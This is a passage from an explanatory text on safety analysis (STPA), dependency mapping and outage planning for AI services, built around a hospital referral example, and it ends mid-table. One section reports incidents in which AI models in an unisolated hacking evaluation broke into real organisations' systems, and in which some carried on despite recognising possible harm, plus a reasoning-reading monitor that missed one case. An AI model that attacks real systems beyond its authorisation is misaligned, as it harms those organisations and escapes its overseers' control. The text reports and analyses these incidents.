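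An Airbus A320 crashed for a similar reason. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by turning the engines' thrust forwards. Because they are dangerous in the air, software blocks them until the aircraft is on the ground. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) reports that the software's test for a landing required 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. On a very wet runway the wheels skimmed over the water, so the test failed and the software blocked the pilots' command to use the reversers. It released them nine seconds after touchdown, which was too late, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire.

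Leveson and Thomas blame the habit of studying parts separately and adding up the results. This works for a machine's weight, because a part weighs the same on a scale as in the machine. It doesn't work when parts behave differently together than alone, or when they affect each other in loops. Nobody could have found the ferry problem by inspecting a car and a ferry separately. Leveson and Thomas call properties that arise from such interactions emergent, and count safety among them.

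Their alternative treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system stays within certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, must enforce each constraint. An accident happens when the controllers fail to do so. A broken part is one possible cause, so the theory still covers the accidents that older methods were designed for.

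A controller can act only on the information it has about the state of what it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. In a person this is a mental picture, and in a program it may be a single stored value, such as "in the air". The A320's software had the wrong value, although its sensors had measured the weight and the wheel speed correctly. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar danger in automatic brakes. While the anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can drop to zero for a moment. If the brake controller then records the aircraft as stopped, it will not brake, even though the aircraft is still rolling.

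### From losses to a control structure

In the first of STPA's four steps, the analyst lists the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, and then the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the referral service, the loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm because treatment came late. The hazard could be "a patient with an urgent condition has no early appointment two days after the letter arrived". "The checking model misses a letter" would not qualify, because it names a component and so describes a cause. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes the analyst overlook others.

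Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. A command arrow means only that somebody can send a command, since the recipient may not receive or obey it. For the referral service, the diagram contains the following.

| Controller | Main actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Service manager | Sets the clerk's hours and the rules for checking | Monthly report on the accuracy of labels |
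| Supplier | Updates both models | Complaints from the hospital |
| Labelling model | Labels letters urgent or routine | None |
| Checking model | Sends disputed letters to the clerk | None |
| Clerk | Decides the label of disputed letters | None after the decision |
| Booking system | Gives out appointments | Number of free appointments |

The last column already shows a weakness. Nobody receives any information about how long letters wait.

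### When "label as routine" is unsafe

In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen: a controller may fail to give a necessary command, give one that is wrong in the circumstances, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for too long or too short a time. The labelling model's main action is to label a letter as routine.

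| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The model labels many routine letters urgent, and early appointments run out |
| Given wrongly | The model labels an urgent letter routine |
| Wrong time or order | The model labels a letter routine before its second page has arrived |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable to a single command |

The circumstances matter because the same action is correct about 950 times a day. They must also describe the actual situation. "The model labels a letter routine when it has misread the letter" would confuse the unsafe action with its cause, which belongs to the next step.

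The last row needs some care because a label takes effect at once, but the patient's place on the ordinary waiting list lasts for weeks. If the family doctor writes again reporting worse symptoms, somebody has to change the label. The analyst would record the danger that nobody does so under a separate action, "change the label", in the row for commands that nobody gives.

An action stays on the list of unsafe actions even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. The hospital could not remove "labels an urgent letter routine" just because the checking model exists. Leveson and Thomas want the designers to prevent the unsafe action as well, since the safeguard may not work when it is needed.

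### A queue that grows while every part meets its target

In the fourth step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule, obey an unsafe command from a higher-level controller or have a wrong process model. Harm can also occur when a correct command has no effect, for example if the clerk labels a letter urgent when no early appointments are left.

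The analyst repeats the third step for every controller. One of the clerk's unsafe actions is labelling a letter "urgent" too late, which could happen in the following scenario.

The clerk can read 60 disputed letters a day and reads them in order of arrival. The checking model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the routine letters and catches half of the urgent letters that the labelling model missed, so the clerk receives about 48 letters a day. The supplier then improves the checking model so that it catches 70 per cent of the missed urgent letters, but it also flags 8 per cent of the routine ones. The clerk now receives about 77 letters a day, so the queue grows by 17 a day. After a week, a new letter waits two days for the clerk. After 20 days, 340 letters are waiting and the wait is nearly six days.

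| Part | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling model | Miss at most 2 per cent of urgent letters | 2 per cent |
| Checking model | Catch at least half of the missed urgent letters | 70 per cent |
| Checking model | Flag at most 10 per cent of routine letters | 8 per cent |
| Clerk | Read 60 letters a day with at most 5 per cent errors | Met |
| Booking system | Book within a minute of receiving a label | Met |

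Nearly all the urgent letters in the queue eventually get the correct label, but too late to help. The service manager has the wrong process model and thinks that the clerk still reads disputed letters on the day they arrive, which was true until the update. The manager will not discover the mistake from the monthly report, because it covers accuracy, which has improved.

The fault tree would show an improvement too. Its top event is "an urgent letter is booked as routine". With the better checking model, the probability of that event falls from 0.0120 to 0.0082 per urgent letter, or from 0.60 to 0.41 wrong bookings a day. However, about 0.67 urgent letters a day now reach the booking system correctly labelled but too late. Altogether, 1.07 urgent patients a day miss a timely appointment, the same number as if the hospital had no checking model.

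An analyst could draw a second tree with the top event "no early appointment within two days" and include the long queue as a basic event. That tree would be accurate, but somebody would first have to think of the queue. It would also be odd to give the queue a probability, because the delay is certain once 77 letters a day arrive for a clerk who can read 60.

The analyst turns the scenario into a requirement by reversing the unsafe action, so the clerk must decide every disputed letter within a day. The hospital could meet this by paying for a little over two more hours of a clerk's time each day. It could also show the manager the age of the oldest unread letter every morning, which would have given a week's warning before the first patient missed the two-day limit. Giving an early appointment to every patient whose letter the clerk has not read within a day could make other urgent patients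 wait longer, because it would add about 17 early appointments a day to the usual 50 or so, and the clinics might not be able to provide them.

### A shrinking quota at Google

An outage at Google followed a similar course. In a USENIX article, Google's reliability engineers describe a program called the quota rightsizer, which reduces an internal service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the rightsizer received usage figures that were far too low for a critical service, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed.

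The designers made the program delay each reduction for several weeks so that somebody could correct a mistake, but it did not notify anyone of the pending change. When the delay ended, the smaller quota took effect and caused a significant outage.

The usage figures were wrong, so this was not a pure case of an accident without a failure. But the rightsizer did what its designers intended, and making it more reliable would only have made it apply the wrong quota more consistently. The system had also been in a hazardous state for weeks, and in that time one message to the right engineer could have prevented the outage. Google's engineers write that they had put much work into the rule for adjusting quotas but understood less well how usage figures reached it. They have since found the same imbalance in other systems.

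### Machine learning in the control structure

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined whether STPA suits machine learning systems. They applied it to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each, they drew three control diagrams with different boundaries, for instance one around data collection and another around daily use.

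The four steps needed little change. The list of losses grew most, because an image generator may cause a loss of creativity or diversity, which safety engineers do not usually consider. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend starting with published lists of harms and consultation with the people affected.

The analysis of the sepsis system includes a scenario that a test of the model might not reveal. The system is supposed to raise an alarm before doctors suspect an infection, but the people who prepare the data could choose measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. A model trained on those measurements might do well on past records but give no early warning in the ward.

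The diagram for the same system also depends on hospital policy. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback that helps them decide, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm controls what they do. In the referral service, an analyst should treat the label as a command, even if the supplier regards it as advice, because the booking system acts on it before anyone has read the letter.

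Rismani and colleagues had more difficulty applying STPA to the model itself, because an STPA boundary should enclose things that somebody can control. Developers choose a model's data and structure, but they do not directly control what it learns and may not understand it. The study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to machine learning. It is weaker evidence that they will find the scenarios that matter, because Rismani and colleagues did not test their scenarios against later incidents.

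In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found that the safety frameworks AI developers publish do not assign anyone to carry out four of the control actions they describe, including pausing a system and reporting incidents.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills in exercises built by an outside partner. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the misuse safeguards included in its released models. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access.

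The first fault was in the test arrangement. Running such a test without safeguards is acceptable only in an isolated environment, and the people in charge thought this one was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the mistake inside the partner's test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about it. In STPA's terms, both had a wrong process model and no feedback to correct it. Anthropic did not identify the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. The company believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

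In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they could reach was a simulation, and the company took this as the explanation. By September it had changed its view, because the models had disregarded or misread considerable evidence that the systems were real.

The clearest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Researchers gave separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time and without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to classify the outputs as coming from a real system. The researchers also restarted the original run from various points, with clearer signs that the environment was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

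STPA helps to separate two faults. Concluding that the internet was simulated, despite evidence that it was real, is a faulty process model. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Carrying on despite a recognised risk of harm, which Anthropic calls recklessness, is a fault in what Leveson and Thomas call the control algorithm, the rule a controller uses to turn its process model into action. Better information about the environment would not have been enough to make Mythos 5 safe. It might have done more for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

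The analogy with ordinary software is limited because nobody can look up what a language model has inferred about its surroundings the way an engineer can look up the stored value in a brake controller. Anthropic admits that in July it relied too heavily on what the models had written. Its study of Mythos 5's internal activity gave only weak signs that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

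This uncertainty also affects monitoring. When Anthropic tested its current monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A newer kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor's feedback came from the controller it was supposed to supervise. A record of network connections would not have depended on the model's reasoning in this way.

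An investigator who looked only at the network would have fixed the connection and left the models unchanged, while one who looked only at the models would have retrained them and perhaps tested them again in the same open environment. Anthropic is working on both, and argues that a model should behave acceptably even when the other layers of protection fail.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, including failure mode analysis and fault trees, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Other researchers have reported more mixed results.

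In the winter of 2014–15, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart applied STPA, fault trees and failure mode analysis to three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. They found more software safety requirements with STPA, but people with little experience needed more time for it. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied failure mode analysis and STPA to a collision avoidance system for cars and found that the two methods gave similar results.

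The most realistic comparison comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which experts from five aviation and space bodies applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already examined by the standard methods. The experts then compared both sets of findings with problems that had appeared in service, which neither group had known about. The experts using STPA had found real flaws that the other teams had missed.

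This design is better than counting the scenarios on each list, because a long list may contain little of importance. The conclusions still rest on the judgement of the participants, who were learning the method as part of the project. Most of them also thought that STPA would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. That opinion is weaker evidence, because everyone in aviation knew what those problems were by then.

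Google's first trial, published in 2021, occupied two engineers part-time for five months. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google's engineers now estimate that each analysis takes some weeks of work, and say they have found hundreds of scenarios. Klein (2025) reports in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that analysing one Google system during its design saved months of rework.

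John Thomas co-wrote the handbook, the aviation report and the account of Google's trial, so the most favourable evidence is not fully independent. Some evidence may also never be disclosed. The aviation experts pointed out that a company has little reason to tell regulators about weaknesses that only a new method has revealed, because doing so could delay its certification.

These studies give the hospital good reason to use STPA alongside its other methods, but not in place of them. Failure mode analysis led directly to the question of what the software does with an unreadable reply. An STPA analyst could reach the same question by examining the feedback and commands between the model and the booking system, but might well stop at a diagram that leaves out such details.

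### No probabilities, and no guarantee

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. The growing queue harms a patient on most days, whereas a missing second page might harm one once a year, and STPA would list both in the same form. A hospital with one programmer and a small budget has to decide which to deal with first.

Leveson and Thomas share Khlaaf's objection to failure probabilities for software, and extend it to people. They instead rank scenarios by the losses they lead to. The objection is a fair warning against inventing a probability that a design contains a flaw, but the ranking does not help the hospital, because both of its scenarios lead to the same loss. Once the analyst had described the queue, they could use simple arithmetic to work out when patients would start to be late and how many would be affected. An analyst can use STPA to find the scenario, and the hospital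 can then measure what it needs to set priorities.

Two analysts may also produce different results. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) conceded that the method had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. The handbook has since supplied detailed instructions, but analysts must still use judgement to choose losses, boundaries and controllers. Google found it hard to teach engineers to draw useful control structures in a short workshop.

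Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would find different hazards, but argue that methods like STPA let others inspect the analyst's judgements. The analyst links every unsafe action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so a reviewer can challenge each link. Leveson and Thomas add that many mistakes in the diagram have little effect. If an analyst draws a command as feedback, they should still find the same scenario later when they look for faulty feedback.

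Both replies work for entries that are in the analysis but are less convincing about omissions. An analyst who left the service manager out of the control structure would have no reason to ask what the manager knows about the queue, and a reviewer who checked every link might not notice. Two people who draw the structure separately and then compare diagrams are more likely to notice the gap.

Leveson and Thomas call the four ways in which a control action can be unsafe "provably complete". This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst still has to find the circumstances that belong in each category. For example, the category "given wrongly" covers an urgent letter in a language the labelling model handles poorly, but an analyst using that category could still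 overlook such letters.

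## Mapping what depends on an AI system

A dependency map of the referral service includes the data centre that runs the models and anyone who merely reuses the labels. An STPA control structure leaves out the data centre, because nobody at the hospital gives it commands, and also leaves out those who only reuse the labels.

The analyst first chooses the service to protect, which should be something that people receive rather than a piece of software. For the hospital, it is an early appointment for every urgent patient within two days of the letter's arrival. The analyst lists what this service depends on, then works upstream by listing what each of those suppliers depends on. They then follow the AI system's outputs downstream to everything that uses them. An analyst who started from the labelling model might leave the manual queue off the map, because the model doesn't depend on that queue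 even though patients do.

The upstream search could go on to power stations and chip factories, but the analyst can reasonably stop where knowing more would not change what the hospital does.

### A graph with labelled edges

A dependency map is a directed graph G = (V, E). V is the set of nodes, which may be programs, organisations or people, and E is the set of edges, or arrows, between them. An edge (u, v) runs from a supplier u to a receiver v and means that v uses something u provides. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws its arrows in the same direction.

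The analyst labels each edge with what passes along it, how long the receiver can do without it, and what the receiver does when it is missing or wrong. These last two cases need separate answers, because a receiver that copes well with a missing value may act on a wrong one without checking.

The waiting times let the analyst estimate when an outage will reach each node. If w(u, v) is how long v can do without u, and t(u) is the time at which u stops, then v stops at:

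t(v) = the smallest t(u) + w(u, v) among the inputs that v cannot replace

If two inputs can replace each other, v stops only after it has lost both, so the formula uses the later of the two times. The formula does not apply to wrong values, which spread as soon as the receiver accepts them.

### The referral service's map

Suppose the hospital has studied its fault tree and moved the checking model to a second company, so that no single company runs both. The labelling model's supplier retrains it on the hospital's final labels. The hospital's planning office also uses the labels in a monthly report on how long urgent and routine patients wait. The regional health authority reads the report when it decides how many early appointments to fund. Neither company knows the report exists.

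The main edges are as follows.

| From | To | What passes | Receiver can wait | If absent | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | Both models | Computing | No time | Models stop | Answers may get worse |
| Cloud region | Hospital login service | Computing | No time | Nobody can sign in | Staff may be refused |
| Labelling model | Referral software | Label | 1 minute | Letter joins the manual queue | Checking model may catch a wrong "routine" |
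| Checking model | Referral software | Second opinion | 1 minute | Letter joins the manual queue | Wrong "routine" stands, or the clerk reads a letter needlessly |
| Login service | Manual queue | Staff access | 8 hours | Staff cannot open the queue | Staff may be refused |
| Referral software or manual queue | Booking system | Final label | 2 days | Patient joins the ordinary waiting list | Appointment weeks too late |
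| Booking system | Waiting-time report | Labels and dates | 1 month | Report is late | Missed urgent patients count as routine |
| Waiting-time report | Health authority | Waiting times | 1 month | Authority keeps its old plan | Too few early appointments |
| Booking system | Labelling model | Labels for training | Months | Model does not improve | Model learns the mistakes |

Two of these nodes were hard to find. The hospital's contracts name the two model companies but not the cloud region, a group of data centres that both companies rent from the same provider. The analyst learned of it by asking each company where its model ran. The analyst found the report by checking which accounts had been reading the booking database.

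### Reading the map

To find single points of failure, the analyst deletes one node, then deletes every node that has lost an input it cannot replace, and repeats the second step until there are no more nodes to delete. If the protected service has been deleted, the first node was a single point of failure. If the analyst deletes the labelling model, letters go to the manual queue and the service survives, as long as there are enough staff to read them. Deleting the cloud region removes both models and the login service, and eventually the manual queue too.

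The waiting times show how long the hospital would have. If the region fails at 9 a.m. on Monday, letters start going to the manual queue a minute later. Staff who have just signed in can work until 5 p.m., when their sessions expire. If they keep up with the queue until then and the region stays down, the first urgent patient drops onto the ordinary waiting list at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, 56 hours after the failure.

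To find hidden shared suppliers, the analyst takes two nodes that are supposed to be independent, lists everything upstream of each, and compares the lists. In the hospital's case, the region is upstream of both models, so changing companies removed one shared supplier but left another, with which the hospital has no contract.

Cen and colleagues call everything on a directed path from a node its descendants. The labelling model's descendants include the waiting-time report and the health authority. The supplier would not think to include either in its safety analysis. Roughly 220 urgent patients a year end up on the ordinary waiting list, and they appear in the report as routine patients with normal waits. The authority may therefore conclude that urgent patients are getting appointments in time and that it does not need to fund more.

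Even an improvement to the model could mislead the authority. If the supplier made the model more cautious, so that it labelled 80 letters a day urgent instead of 50, the report would show a sudden 60 per cent rise in urgent illness.

The list of descendants covers everything a failure could harm, but some of them may barely be affected. An outage lasting one afternoon would at most slightly distort the monthly figure that reaches the authority.

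A cycle is a path that leads back to its starting point. The retraining loop, which the fault tree could not represent, is one more arrow on the map, from the booking system back to the labelling model. Cloudflare's dashboard was also part of a cycle, because customers needed it to bypass the proxy and its login depended on that same proxy.

### A map of the AI industry

Cen and colleagues used the same kind of graph to map the organisations that develop and use AI. They started from 36 major model providers and searched Google month by month for news of deals and partnerships from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The graph covers about 9,700 actors, most of them companies. They did most of their analysis on the 4,520 actors that appear at least three times, and counted a relationship once for each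 month in which a document mentioned it.

Google has the most established links (1,345), followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting the actors within two steps downstream changes the order. NVIDIA then comes first with 1,817, and Amazon, which has well under half as many links as Google, reaches nearly as many actors.

The companies with the most links are not the furthest upstream. Cen and colleagues also calculated each actor's SpringRank, a score that is higher for actors that mostly supply others and lower for those that mostly receive. For the supply of goods and services, the chip manufacturer TSMC scored highest, although it is not among the 15 actors with the most links. Government bodies and large corporate customers scored lowest.

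To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is company i's share of the recorded relationships. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equally sized companies that would give the same index.

| Part of the network | Companies | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,677 | 51 |
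| Chips and computing | 740 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 38 |

The figure for models may partly reflect the method. A search that starts from 36 model providers will find those providers in most of its results, so it is not surprising that the network looks like 28 equal companies. Another source supports the finding on chips. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) also describes specialised chips as the most concentrated part of the supply chain.

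Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give conflicting results. The share held by the top tenth of companies has grown since late 2023. They also measure how many companies with equal shares would produce the same level of concentration. That number has trended upwards too, which by itself would mean that relationships are spreading out. The number of companies in the network also grew, which makes the two trends hard to compare.

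To look for chokepoints, the researchers grouped actors that deal mostly with one another into communities, then counted each actor's links to other communities. Google has the most (574), followed by OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Among chip and computing companies, NVIDIA has 165, over three times as many as AMD, which is second. These counts show how widely a failure might be felt, but not whether customers could switch to another supplier. The hospital's map has an "if absent" column for that information, but the industry map does not.

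### What the industry map leaves out

Cen and colleagues used only public documents, so confidential deals are missing. They searched in English, from a single location, and could not get past many paywalls. Coverage is densest around the large model providers where they began, and thinner for companies such as a hospital's software supplier. About 80 per cent of the monthly relationships are supported by a single document. Documents about the same relationship may conflict. In February 2026, one report described NVIDIA as planning to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another described it as close to a deal for about $20 billion.

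The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, and found one that the language model had marked as proposed when it was already established. This is good evidence that the recorded relationships match the documents, but it does not show how many relationships are missing.

The lack of a link between two companies on this map is therefore weak evidence that they are independent. If the hospital looked up its two model companies and found no connection, it would still have to ask them where their models run.

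### Companies and technical parts

A map of companies differs from a map of technical parts even when both are accurate. Cen and colleagues treat Google, DeepMind and Gemini as one node, but an engineer might divide them into hundreds of services that can fail separately. If both of the hospital's model companies rent from Amazon, a company map shows that they share a supplier, while a technical map might show them using the same region or two that are far apart. Two companies that have no dealings with each other may also have built their models on the same free software library.

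Each map suits different events. A bankruptcy or a trade ban affects a company and could cut off everything it supplies, whereas a flood or a faulty update affects particular machines or programs. The two maps can differ completely for an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download. The Financial Stability Board notes that a customer can keep such a model on its own machines, while a closed model may tie the customer to the vendor's infrastructure. If the hospital ran an open-weight model itself, the developer could go out of business without stopping the service.

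Financial ties between companies can also form cycles. In Cen and colleagues' data, Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A technical map would show only Microsoft's computers supplying OpenAI, but the financial cycle matters for judging whether these companies could get into difficulty together.

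### Bills of materials for AI

A customer can learn what is inside a product from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a nested list of the product's components. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its SBOM guidance in July 2026 with partner agencies from 13 other countries. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026) calls for every component to be listed, including the components of components. If an entry is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether they do not know the information or are withholding it. The hospital could adopt the same rule, because a blank space looks as if nothing is there, while a node marked "unknown" shows the hospital what to ask the supplier.

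CISA was already arguing in 2023 that these lists should cover AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the first detailed G7 guidance on how to do this. The voluntary guidance groups the entries into seven clusters: the bill itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance.

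Several entries would help the hospital draw the upstream half of its map. A model's lineage lists any earlier model that its developer adapted, so the hospital might discover that its two "different" models derive from the same one. The dataset entries might show that both were trained on the same letters. The data-flow entry lists other companies' services that the system calls while it runs. These entries record what a product includes, so their arrows point from the product to its parts. The analyst has to reverse the arrows before adding them to the map.

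No entry explicitly covers the cloud region, so the hospital could receive two complete bills and still not learn that its models share a region. The waiting-time report would not appear either, because a bill lists what went into a product, and the hospital made the report from the product's output. The G7 group also considered an entry for how much a system decides by itself, but left it out partly because countries may address this in other ways, such as safety rules. For the referral service, that entry would have recorded that most bookings involve no human review.

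The group accepts that a bill of materials does not by itself make a supply chain secure, and recommends connecting it to tools that look for known vulnerabilities. Such lists are most useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a component, because a customer with a searchable list can quickly find out whether it uses that component.

### Registers of financial firms' suppliers

The EU requires financial institutions to do part of this mapping. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they must keep a register of all their contracts for outside technology services. In its notice *DORA* (2026), De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, told firms to submit their registers in March so that the annual search for critical providers could begin.

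Supervisors can pool the registers to see how many firms use the same supplier, which no single firm can see. According to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*, authorities collected registers in April and May 2025, and in November they named 19 providers as critical to European finance. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that EU-level oversight of the 19 has been fully operational since January 2026. Mitratech, a software vendor, names 14 of them in *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk*. The 14 include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

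After workshops with 13 banks, ECB Banking Supervision (2025) found that most had built their own models for assessing credit and detecting fraud, but tended to run them on cloud providers' machines. A register of contracts would list such a bank's dependence on AI as an ordinary cloud contract. The Financial Stability Board found the same difficulty when it surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Many already collected data on outside suppliers but struggled to identify the risks specific to AI. Few had assessed how critical the AI services were.

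So far, supervisors have learned more about the shared infrastructure that AI runs on than about AI itself. Claudia Buch (2026), who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, warned in June that failures could become systemic if many institutions relied on the same models, data, cloud infrastructure or providers. Her warning is a reasonable inference from the concentration among suppliers, but not a measurement of how many banks use the same model.

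The submitted data also have quality problems, which led European authorities to add an extra review in 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*. Eurofi reports that supervisors named subcontracting as one of their next subjects. That would take them one step further upstream, to the level where the hospital found its shared region.

Hospitals could also pool their maps. If 20 of them used the same labelling model, an outage would leave all 20 looking for temporary staff on the same morning. A plan that would work for one hospital alone might then fail because the others had made the same plan.

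### Keeping the map current

Critics object that a dependency map is out of date as soon as somebody draws it, which is largely true of the inside of a hosted service. CISA wants a new bill of materials for every software version, but concedes that cloud software changes so often that this might overwhelm the provider and the customer. It suggests automating the process, so that customers can fetch a snapshot of the current list through a programming interface. Cen and colleagues likewise rerun their searches regularly instead of publishing a finished map.

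Automation helps less with mapping downstream dependencies. A program can log who reads the booking database, but someone still has to find out that a planner is using the labels to advise the health authority. The hospital can ask about such uses during existing approvals, such as those for new contracts or data access requests. It can also record who confirmed each dependency and when, so that staff know which ones to check again.

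Most errors in an old map do little harm. If the supplier replaces a software library, the hospital's plans probably stay the same. But suppose the checking model's company moves it to another region, the hospital records the change, and a year later the company moves it back without telling the hospital. The map then shows a protection that no longer exists, which is worse than having no map if the hospital has cut its manual staff because of it. The hospital should check the few edges its plans rely on far more often than the rest, and its contracts should require both companies to give notice before they move a model.

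## Outages, model changes and fallback arrangements

How often the referral service stops depends on the availability of every part it cannot do without. A part's availability is the share of time in which it works:

availability = average working time ÷ (average working time + average outage)

A service that needs several parts at once works only while all of them work. If they fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs. Suppose the labelling model's supplier is available 99.5 per cent of the time, as the fault tree assumed, and the hospital's internet connection and referral software are each available 99.9 per cent of the time:

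0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.993

Automatic sorting then stops for about 61 hours a year, and the supplier alone accounts for 44 of them.

The service also needs the checking model, because a letter without a second opinion joins the manual queue. Hosting that model with a second company makes the service less available, because the service then needs both companies. While one supplier hosted both models, a single outage could stop both without adding to the total downtime. Now that another company hosts the checking model, also at 99.5 per cent availability, the two can fail at different times, and the total could reach 105 hours.

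The result is the opposite if either of two providers can provide the function, because the hospital then loses it only when both are down. If the providers fail independently and each is available 99.5 per cent of the time, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime instead comes from causes that stop both (a beta factor of 0.2), both are down for about 9 hours a year, 40 times as long. A second provider for the labelling model would still cut the original 61 hours to about 26, and two thirds of the remainder would come from the hospital's own connection and software.

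An average also gives little information about how long any one outage lasts. An availability of 99.5 per cent over a year could mean 44 outages of an hour each, which would harm no patient because letters can wait two days, or one outage of nearly two days. OpenAI notes on its status page, for example in *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations for Free and Go plans*, that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a given customer's availability may differ from the published average.

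### Incident records from inside Microsoft

Two studies used Microsoft's internal records. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with an equal number from other cloud services, and classified the severe ones by hand. Their data ran from June 2020 to February 2024. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu examined all 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs language models for customers.

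Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38 per cent of the AI incidents, compared with 14 per cent of incidents in other cloud services. The AI incidents also took 72 per cent longer on average to bring under control. Likely reasons include the difficulty of tracing a bad answer to one of many possible causes, and immature monitoring, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

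In the later study, 60 per cent of the incidents began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and carries out requests. The most common fault there was a request timing out. Monitors caught 74 per cent of the incidents before customers reported them. That rate is higher than the earlier study's, but the two are not comparable because the later study counted only severe incidents on one platform.

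Ranganathan and colleagues also report that 150 of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint, an address to which customers send requests. A customer with access to a second endpoint might have kept working through most of them. Microsoft's engineers rerouted traffic to resolve only seven incidents.

A quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to bring under control. In May, a quarter took more than about 49 hours, slightly longer than a referral letter can wait. The service may have worked for many customers during that time, so these are not lengths of complete outages. Neither study published the total hours of lost service, so neither can confirm or refute an availability figure like 99.5 per cent.

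Outages may also come in clusters. On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers caused errors in ChatGPT and its programming interface, according to OpenAI (2026). Service recovered after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against traffic attacks then caused a second wave of disruption, which ended nearly seven hours after the incident began. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported four incidents at OpenAI in four days that week. A hospital that had planned its overtime around one short outage a week would have been short of staff.

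### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026

Many people keep a rival AI service as a backup. Outages of one service are common, but on 3 September 2026, three of the best-known services had trouble at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual. The times below are in UTC and come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and a copy of OpenAI's status record.

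| Service | Start | End | What the company gave as the cause |
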